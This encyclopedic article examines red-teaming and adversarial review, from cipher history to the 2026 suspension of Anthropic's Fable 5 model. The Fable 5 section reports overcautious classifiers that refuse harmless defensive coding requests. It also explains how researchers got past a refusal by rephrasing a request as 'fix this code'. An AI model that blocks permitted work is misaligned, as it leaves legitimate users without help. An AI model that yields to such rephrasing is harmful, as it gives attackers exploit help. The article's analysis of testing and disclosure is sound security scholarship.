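# Red-teaming and adversarial review as a standard for validating safety and security claims

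## Why a designer's own confidence is weak evidence of security

Red-teaming means assigning people or programs to attack a system to find its flaws. Armies, software companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all use it. It is one form of adversarial review, in which reviewers try to show that a system or an argument fails. They usually test a security claim, a statement that a system resists a particular attacker with a particular goal. For example, a security claim might be that a thief who steals a certain laptop cannot read the files on it. An attack that achieves what the claim rules out is called a break. For reasons that predate computers, security specialists give more weight to failed attempts at a break than to the designer's own assurances.

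Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, deciphered messages as a pastime. In his 1864 autobiography, reprinted in part in MacTutor's *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes*, he wrote that everyone even slightly acquainted with deciphering believes he can construct a cipher that nobody else can read, and that cleverer people believe this more firmly. Babbage had believed it himself for years. He and Davies Gilbert, a President of the Royal Society, once compared ciphers that each thought unbreakable, found that they had invented the same one, and took the coincidence as confirmation of their belief.

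The cipher used two concentric cardboard rings, with the alphabet in order on the outer ring and scrambled on the inner. The writer found the first letter of the message on the outer ring and wrote down the letter opposite. He then turned the inner ring until the letter just written stood opposite *a*, so the substitution changed with each letter. Many years later Babbage described the scheme to a friend, Dr Fitton, who agreed that it was safe. By then three people had agreed that the cipher was secure, and no one had attacked it. While explaining it, Babbage saw a possible way to break it. Fitton sent him a test message, which Babbage proved did not follow the agreed rule because Fitton's sister, who had helped to compose it, had mistaken the rule. He soon read both the faulty message and a corrected one.

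The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that anyone, amateur or expert, can create an algorithm "that he himself can't break". Engineers now repeat this wording, and the writer Cory Doctorow later named the idea Schneier's law. The historian David Kahn had made much the same observation in *The Codebreakers*. Schneier later wrote in *Schneier's Law* that people go wrong when they offer their own failure to break their design as evidence that nobody can break it.

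A designer's failure to break their own system is weak evidence that it is secure, because a designer who thinks of a successful attack changes the design to stop it. The finished system is therefore almost certain to resist the attacks its designer knows about, and trying them again provides little new information.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described cipher design in a way that makes this bias exact. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), treated it as a game of two moves. The designer chooses a system *s*. The codebreaker learns the choice and then picks a method of attack *m*. The result is W(*s*, *m*), the average work that the method needs to break the system. A good codebreaker picks the cheapest method, so the designer has to make the smallest value of W as large as possible. But a designer working alone can take the minimum only over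 *K*, the set of methods already thought of, and

min W(*s*, *m*) over *m* in *K* ≥ min W(*s*, *m*) over all *m*.

If a designer correctly calculates how much work each known attack takes, the resulting estimate of security can be too high but never too low, because a new attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Shannon thought this had been the weakness of many systems, whose designers had guarded against all the known attacks before codebreakers invented new ones.

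Repairing a design after each break does not show that it is now secure. Schneier tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cryptographer the same cipher, patched each time against the last attack. The cryptographer finally laid out three envelopes, each containing a different attack on the cipher. The man was to open one and come back when he had discovered the other two attacks, but he never returned.

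Experts suffer from the same bias. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, collects failures of cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other and agree on keys. In 1982 Denning and Sacco proposed a protocol in which Alice sends Bob a fresh secret key and the time, signs the pair, and encrypts the result so that only Bob can read it. Bob can remove the encryption, re-encrypt the signed part for Charlie, and send it to him. The signed part doesn't name its intended recipient, so Charlie finds a valid signature and takes Bob for Alice. The protocol is only three messages long, but the flaw went unnoticed for twelve years after publication, until Abadi found it in 1994. Lowe found that an attacker sitting between two users could defeat a protocol Needham himself had helped design in 1978. As with the Denning-Sacco protocol, the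 fix was to put the names into the messages.

Schneier also connects his law with psychological research on overconfidence, in which participants who scored in the 12th percentile placed themselves, on average, in the 62nd. Overconfidence may well explain the amateur with the envelopes, but it does not explain Needham or Babbage's remark about clever people. The limited number of attacks that any one person can think of explains all three.

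### Why the design has to be public

Outsiders can supply the missing attacks only if they know what they are attacking. The classic argument for letting them know comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) sets six requirements for an army's cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures its tables, code books and machines, though it can still depend on keeping the key secret. Too many people in an army handle the tables, code books and machines, and the enemy may capture them in any skirmish.

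The modern form of Kerckhoffs' principle is that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should regard everything else as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Kerckhoffs himself went further in practice than most of those who cite him. He wanted the French war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could pass to anyone and neighbouring countries could copy. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that his article also calls for publishing and teaching attacks, because he believed officers would stop making blunders with good ciphers only after learning to break ciphers themselves.

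He told a story about the ministry's existing arrangements. During the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch from a military attaché arrived on a Sunday, when the official who held the key was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading it without the key, and the officer did so in a few hours.

Shannon stated the principle as an assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He conceded that real codebreakers often do not know it, but defended the assumption as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually find out. He added that any remaining uncertainty about the design can be counted as part of the key. Counted this way, a secret design may add little security. A codebreaker who cannot tell which of three equally likely kinds of cipher is in use has three times as many possibilities to consider, while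 two extra binary digits of key would multiply the possibilities by four.

When a system's security depends only on keeping the key secret, its designer can show the mechanism to any number of critics without weakening the system. *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, gives this as a main reason for open design. Defenders of closed designs answer that publication helps attackers, and some companies compromise by inviting a restricted group of reviewers, but they may invite the wrong people. The chapter's example is WEP, an early standard for encrypting wireless networks. Anyone could in principle join the WEP committee, but members had to pay a substantial fee, which apparently kept security researchers away. When researchers examined the finished standard, they immediately found several problems.

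Publishing a cipher does not mean that anyone will try to break it. Schneier warned amateurs in 1998 that cryptographers are busy and study ciphers that are widely used, come from respected designers or are likely to yield a publishable result. An obscure cipher may have stayed unbroken for years because nobody has looked at it.

### How security differs from reliability

Engineers can show that a product's functions work by using them, but no amount of ordinary use can show that the product is secure. If a word processor prints, its print function works. But a safe that opens to the right combination may still open to a safecracker, as Schneier (1997) observed in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*.

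LibreTexts distinguishes positive goals from negative ones. "Alice can read file *x*" is a positive goal. The designer can test it by asking Alice to try, and she will complain if she fails. "Lucifer cannot read file *x*" is a negative goal. The designer has to block every route to the file, but Lucifer needs only one and has no reason to report it if he finds it. The designer therefore doesn't get the complaints that normally help improve a product.

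The source of the failures differs too. In his foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier contrasts "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, with "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent makes them go wrong in the worst way at the worst time. Suppose a program misbehaves on one input in a trillion. Users who hit inputs at random will hardly ever see the fault, but an attacker who finds that input can make the program fail every time. Böhme and Moore conclude that game theory suits security better than probability theory, because attackers anticipate the defender's rules and adapt to them.

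Anderson and Needham describe a British bank whose cash machines worked well for honest customers but were not secure against thieves. To keep the machines running while its central computer was busy at night, the bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but did not link it to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder wrote a stranger's account number onto his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the stranger's money. A year of ordinary withdrawals would not have revealed the flaw, because honest customers don't rewrite their cards.

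Averages are still useful for measuring how often attacks succeed, but they mislead when they come from ordinary use and are treated as evidence about attacks. A security claim therefore needs a threat model, which describes the assumed attacker's aims, knowledge, access, skill and budget.

### From war games to AI models

Appointing an opponent is a centuries-old practice, but the term "red team" comes from the Cold War. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the US military, which by the 1960s used it for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security borrowed the term for people with hacking skills who imitate an attacker's tactics and try to get into a network or a building. In penetration testing, a closely related practice, hired experts look for ways into a computer system.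 Some writers reserve "red-teaming" for exercises that start from a model of a particular adversary, while others use the terms loosely. According to LibreTexts, penetration exercises on many different systems all showed that users could gain unauthorised access.

AI developers also adopted the term red-teaming. Most of their red-teaming is of language models, programs that generate text in response to a written prompt. A model trained on a great deal of text may be able to help with a crime or a weapon, so developers add safeguards to prevent this. For example, they may train the model to refuse, or add filters that screen requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, so an attacker can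 ask a series of questions without finding a new method each time.

Yet "AI red-teaming" is also a name for activities that have little to do with breaking safeguards. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined it as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and counted discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. A tester can find those without imitating any attacker. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, on systems from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON, and found little common method:

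- Some exercises looked for risks to national security, while more of them looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.
- The attackers were chosen experts in some cases, crowdworkers or conference visitors in others, and in others again language models prompting a language model.
- Crowds worked against the clock through the public interface. Experts usually had more time, and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards.

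These choices affected the findings. Crowdworkers short of time kept returning to topics where harmful answers were easy to elicit, and harder topics may have gone untested.

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that red-teaming is also confused with capability elicitation, which means testing a model to learn what it can do. If a model gives no useful answer to a dangerous question, its safeguards may have worked, or it may have been unable to answer. CSET suggests running the same tests on a version of the model without safeguards to distinguish these two cases.

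### What red-teaming is not

Benchmark testing scores a system on a fixed set of tasks. The security equivalent is a static test, which uses a list of attacks written before the defence and not adjusted to it. A static test takes little effort to run and makes defences easy to compare. But real attackers aren't limited to the listed attacks, and a developer can prepare for them in advance.

Auditors check a system, or the organisation behind it, against requirements written beforehand, whereas a red team may succeed by a route that no requirement mentions. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's warning that people may share less about possible vulnerabilities when a red-team exercise is treated as an audit.

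Mathematical proof could give more assurance than any of these, because it can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. It does so for the one-time pad, which combines each binary digit of a message with a digit of random key. According to Rutgers University's notes on cryptography, an intercepted message reveals nothing about its contents, however much computing power the enemy has, if the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. Few users can deliver that much key in secret. Practical ciphers use short keys and rely on the assumption that no shortcut beats trying every key, which according to the Rutgers notes nobody can ever prove. Shannon hoped for a partial substitute, a cipher that could be broken only by solving some other problem already known to be laborious. The security claim would then depend on a problem more people have studied, but someone would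 still have to establish that the problem is hard.

A proof also covers only the system it describes. In 1998 the company TriStrata received favourable press for a "one-time pad" product. Schneier's consulting firm read the documentation and reported that the product did not use a one-time pad, so the proofs of the one-time pad's security did not apply to it.

### The standard in its strong form

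Security specialists resort to attacking a system when they can't prove it secure, its designer is biased, and ordinary use reveals little about its security. This requires more than a promise that a red team will look at the product. CSET notes that people often hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe, when red-teaming can only try to measure how safe it is.

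In the strong form of this standard, a security claim should be accepted only after competent, informed and motivated attackers have tried to break the system and failed, with the record of their attempts open to others. Schneier judges competence by what a person has already broken. When a stranger says they believe a system is secure, he replies, "Show me what you've broken". He applied the rule to his own team, which spent over 1,000 hours attacking Twofish, its entry in a public competition for a new standard cipher, and he held that the cipher's strength lay in that analysis and not in the design. Attackers also have to know the design, for the reasons Kerckhoffs and Shannon gave, and they need a motive to continue after their first ideas fail, whether money, reputation or rivalry. Other people must be able to see who tried, with what access and for how long, because otherwise they are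 still relying on the designer's word.

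## Stating a claim so that an attack can refute it

The developer and the attackers need to agree on what counts as a successful attack before anyone can tell whether one has succeeded. A claim such as "the model is safe against cyber misuse" is too vague for them to do this, so no result would oblige the developer to withdraw it. If a tester gets the model to explain how an old computer virus spread, the developer can answer that it meant more serious misuse. If another tester gives up after an afternoon, the developer can report that the model withstood an attack.

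### What to settle before the test

A threat model starts with the asset, the thing an attacker must not obtain or damage. In the stolen laptop example, the asset was the files. An AI developer is usually protecting something less definite, a capability that criminals would not otherwise have. In cybersecurity, defenders often need the same capability, because a company that wants to repair its software and a thief who wants to break into it both have to find the flaws.

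Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups for this reason. It intends its filters to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). The filters also block many low-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, but they should let through benign requests, such as fixing a known flaw. A tester who obtains a ransomware program and one who obtains a list of well-known bugs have both got past the filters, but Anthropic badly wants to withhold only the ransomware.

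The attacker's goal has to be equally specific, because getting one forbidden answer is much easier than getting a model to carry out a whole intrusion. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for a single question, those that last through a conversation, and those that still work while the model carries out a long task on its own.

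The claim should also state what knowledge and access the attacker has. Kerckhoffs and Shannon would assume that the attacker knows how the safeguards work. Attackers with white-box access can also see the system's internals, while those with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Black-box access also varies. One attacker may have a hundred accounts, while another may lose their only account as soon as the developer notices the attack.

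The attacker's skill and budget matter because almost any safeguard will fail against someone with enough of both. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, compared four leading models by estimating what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For two of them, the estimate was under $300.

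The choice of attacker also affects which dangers a test can reveal. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides cyberattacks into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the resulting harm. A jailbreak that lets novices do competent work would mainly add attackers. A jailbreak that helps only experts might make each attack more likely to succeed without adding attackers, and a test with novices would miss that danger.

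The success criterion must state how many tasks the attack has to work on, how reliably, and what baseline its results are compared with. The baseline matters because withholding a result achieves little if the attacker could get it from a search engine. The criterion must also allow for some safeguard failures. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST has proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A developer's claim that a model "cannot be jailbroken" can therefore be rejected without testing.

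Finally, the parties need to name a judge before they know the result, because the developer has a reason to play down a successful attack and the attacker has a reason to exaggerate it.

With these points settled, the vague claim might become the following one, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

> This claim covers an attacker who knows how the safeguards work, uses only ordinary paid accounts, and has $20,000 and 300 hours of expert time. For 90 days after release, that attacker will not find one reusable method that makes the model write working exploits for more than 5 of 50 test programs. Each program contains a flaw that no other public model can exploit in the same number of attempts. The developer and the attackers will jointly choose three outside specialists to run the exploits and count those that work.

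Six working exploits would refute this claim, whatever the developer thought of them, but five would not. The claim is also much narrower than the original. It does not cover ransomware, dishonest employees or an attacker with $2 million, so a developer who wants to reassure customers about those has to state and test further claims.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a model's safeguards had failed, and they had no claim stated so that an attack could refute it. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that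 act as filters. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

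On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

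Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a post on X in which David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, set out the administration's case. Sacks wrote that a partner both sides trusted had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the guardrails or take the model down, and he refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon would be hard to describe as anything but serious, and he noted that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

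The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. White House officials told Politico that they turned to export controls only after hours of asking for cooperation, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had not previously heard about a national security threat. In the formal letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick emphasized a different concern, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic said that officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

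Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on handling software vulnerabilities. She described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5 to "review the code for security issues". It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

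Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. Defenders need to find, fix and test flaws every day, and in her view Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are. Anthropic also acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. That is closer to an attack than Moussouris's phrase about testing repairs suggests, although defenders can use the same script to test a repair.

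In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described the finding as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and argued that weaker models could do the same. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar argument.

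Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that that particular output gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. Officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards, and one told Axios that other models raised no such concern because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. A direct test would have been to ask Fable 5 to "fix" programs whose flaws only Mythos could find. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe a test of this kind.

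### Three meanings of "break"

The parties agreed on most of what Amazon's researchers had done but disagreed about whether it was a break. Sacks considered getting past the guardrails a break. Anthropic had never promised to prevent that. It had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist and that it aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. Moussouris thought the guardrails should not have stopped the request at all.

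Anthropic's position was the most precise of the three but still could not settle the matter. It wrote that its safeguards "greatly reduce" the likelihood of misuse, without giving the likelihood before or after. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards and unblock "a wide range" of cyber capabilities, and said that no tester had found one. Yet according to CNAS, Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 records that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long tasks that the model performs on its own. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic did not specify how many requests a jailbreak must work on to be universal.

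The parties also had no agreed judge. Amazon, which reported the flaw, was an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic chose Moussouris, but an official told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". The administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. On 26 June, CNAS wrote that the severity of the jailbreak was still contested and proposed a permanent procedure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would work with the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on other developers' models. Officials would then choose a response to match the danger, from a repair to the withdrawal of public access. This procedure would probably have shown, before the government acted, whether weaker models could do the same.

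### The repair and its cost

Although Anthropic considered the finding minor, it trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure comes from a static test and applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it, would try something other than "fix this code".

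Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She added that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos.

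Anthropic published a success rate for the repair but no figure for the additional refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement justified them. A testable claim about safeguards needs to limit both the harmful requests that get through and the harmless ones that are refused, because a developer could satisfy the first limit alone by refusing everything. The illustrative claim above has only the first limit. It would need a further sentence, for example that the model will answer at least 98% of a fixed sample of ordinary programming requests.

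### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The model for it was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
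|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work, or speeds experts up considerably | Existing tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability, which scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | The jailbreak works at the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy to find | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

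Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much the attacker must know about handling language models. A jailbreak can require great skill in prompting and still produce something that helps only novice hackers.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders cannot lower the resulting level, but they can raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, for instance because the jailbreak has revealed a grave new flaw in widely used software, because a fix is unlikely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. In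 one of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks receives CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

If the capability gain is zero, the scores are not added and the jailbreak receives CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by many Java programs. Attackers could run their own commands on a vulnerable machine by getting it to log a certain line of text. Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. The attacker would have gained a great deal, and the jailbreak's score would have reflected that. A jailbreak that produces the same output today receives CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains no capability.

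Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools helps developers decide how urgently to respond, since a flaw that every scanner already reports is not an emergency. The comparison is less suitable for judging whether safeguards are improving. A jailbreak's severity level can fall because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, without any repair to the original model. If every developer measures its failures against what the others already allow, all the models could become more dangerous while each new jailbreak scores close to zero.

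In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on the share of developers and models that a jailbreak affects, so a technique that works on all the models tested earns four points out of ten for that alone. Anthropic's scale instead lowers the score when every other model can produce the same output.

The scale also cannot show whether a security claim has failed. Anthropic's evidence indicates that the Amazon technique added nothing to what weaker models could do, so its capability gain would be zero and its level CJS-0. But if Anthropic had claimed that Fable 5 would never search code for security flaws, the same technique would have refuted that claim. Graders therefore need the original claim as well as the severity level to recognise a break that does no harm.

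### Should a developer write the scale?

Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of the suspension, and it would probably give the jailbreak that led to the suspension its lowest level. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will face the same doubts as a vulnerability score maintained by software vendors. Its author would prefer an outside owner such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. He has an interest in that project as a founding member, but so do several AI companies, including Anthropic.

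Anthropic's draft includes some protection against leniency, because a company that reaches a level of "high" cannot then lower it to "medium". Amazon, which reported the flaw in Fable 5, also helped to draft the scale. Developers also know things about jailbreaks that they would have to teach an outside committee.

But the rule against lowering a score applies only after someone has calculated it. Most of the judgement comes earlier, in deciding which tools to use for comparison and whether an expert would really have found the output useful. A developer who wants a low level only has to make generous assumptions about what other models can do. Developers already dispute such findings. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has reported jailbreaks to many developers, writes with his co-authors in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen but contest the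 severity, and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

Wider membership would not remove the conflict of interest if all the members sell AI models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a similar rating system in November 2026. A government grader has interests too, as the quarrel between Anthropic and the administration showed. The more practical safeguard is to let developers help write the scale but have someone else assign the scores, in a way that lets other specialists repeat the comparison with weaker models. In June, other specialists could not easily repeat it because Amazon's report was private and few people outside the dispute knew exactly what Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to do.

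Even an independent grader would need more than a severity level. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, yet none of the four axes covers what the model is connected to. Similarly, the basic CVSS score does not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, and the US government's cybersecurity agency eventually stopped basing its repair deadlines on it. Anyone making a security claim about an AI model therefore has to specify the deployment too, including the tools and data the model can access.

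## How attacks are organised and carried out

A test attack on a working bank or power station can do real damage, so the owner and the attackers agree on rules of engagement before they start. The rules state who has authorised the attack, since the same acts would be crimes without permission. They also list the buildings, computers and people the attackers may target, set safety limits, name the people who will know about the exercise in advance, and provide for a debriefing at which attackers and defenders compare what they did. Governments require some owners to hold such exercises. The programmes for American nuclear plants and European financial firms differ most in whether the defenders know that an attack is coming.

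### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has staged mock assaults on them since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Each site faced one about every eight years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the NRC now evaluates every site every three years. The plant must defend against a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics.

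The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the agency ran the exercises in 2025. Inspectors walk around the site, study the guards' positions and play through attacks on a mock-up of the plant. They write scenarios that target possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force then carries out the scenarios at the real plant. It tries to reach enough safety equipment, and pretends to destroy it, that the loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. One team of guards fights the mock force with simulated weapons while another keeps protecting the plant from real intruders.

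Guards at nuclear power plants know the date of a force-on-force exercise in advance. The NRC (2013) gave safety and logistics as the reasons, since the plant has to organise two security teams at once. The exercise therefore shows whether a prepared guard force can carry out its plan, but little about how alert the guards are on an ordinary night. The nuclear industry hired the mock attackers to the NRC's specifications, and special forces personnel independently evaluated their performance, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*.

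In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises, two at a nuclear fuel processing plant and the rest at power stations. It judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective, and cancelled three more because of bad weather or a lapse in government funding. In a marginal exercise, the attackers "destroy" some but not all of their target equipment. In an ineffective one, the guards fail to show that they can carry out the approved plan. The NRC has recorded between zero and two ineffective exercises a year since 2018, and it rated the weakness behind each as having very low security significance. Outsiders cannot check these ratings because the NRC withholds the details to keep them from possible attackers.

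The NRC is now giving up control of the exercises. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commission's decision to give plants a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the cycle that ends in 2028, each plant will run its own exercise and the agency will only observe. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the wider overhaul of security inspections on the ground that it keeps the same basic goals while using about half the resources. Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and objected to the conflict of interest.

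Lyman's objection is strong. A plant that designs its own test has a reason to choose attacks it can defeat, and an observer who watches the guards win does not see the harder attack the plant left out. The commission told its staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines, but the exercises are one of the main ways the NRC could notice a decline.

### Covert attacks on financial firms

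The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow. Authorities select which financial firms must be tested, based on their importance and reliance on computers. The attackers imitate criminals or states that might plausibly target the firm, and they may exploit its staff and procedures as well as its technology, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines a single system.

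*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which follow a European Central Bank framework. Outside specialists first spend about four weeks studying where the firm is exposed and who is likely to attack it. The testers then have at least 12 weeks to attack the live systems behind the firm's critical functions and reach targets agreed in advance.

Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, which has a codename. The Commission reasoned that security staff who knew would be more alert than usual, which would alter the result. The same reasoning suggests that the announced nuclear exercises make guards look better than they would in a real attack. Keeping a nuclear exercise secret would be more dangerous than keeping a bank's test secret, however, because armed guards might fire on intruders they believed to be real.

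Attacks on live systems can crash them, or destroy or expose data. The control team therefore manages the risks throughout, and managers from a public authority follow each stage. The Commission encourages authorities not to let these managers supervise the same firm during the test. A firm has less reason to hide an embarrassing result from a manager who does not also supervise it.

Testers have less time than many criminals and must obey the law. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, provided the authority agrees. Without this help, one strong outer defence could stop the testers from learning anything about the defences behind it. But a reader of the test report who doesn't know about the leg-up could easily conclude that the outer defence had failed.

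After the attack, the testers and the firm's defenders exchange reports and replay it step by step. They then work together on other possible attacks, including any the testers could not finish. The Bank of England (2025) reported common findings from CBEST, a similar British programme, and warned that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. A bank that closes only the route the testers used repeats the mistake of Schneier's amateur, who patched his cipher after each break.

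### Experts, contests and automated search

AI developers can run far more attacks than power station operators can, because an attack on a model often consists only of text. Developers get attacks from hired experts, open contests and automated search.

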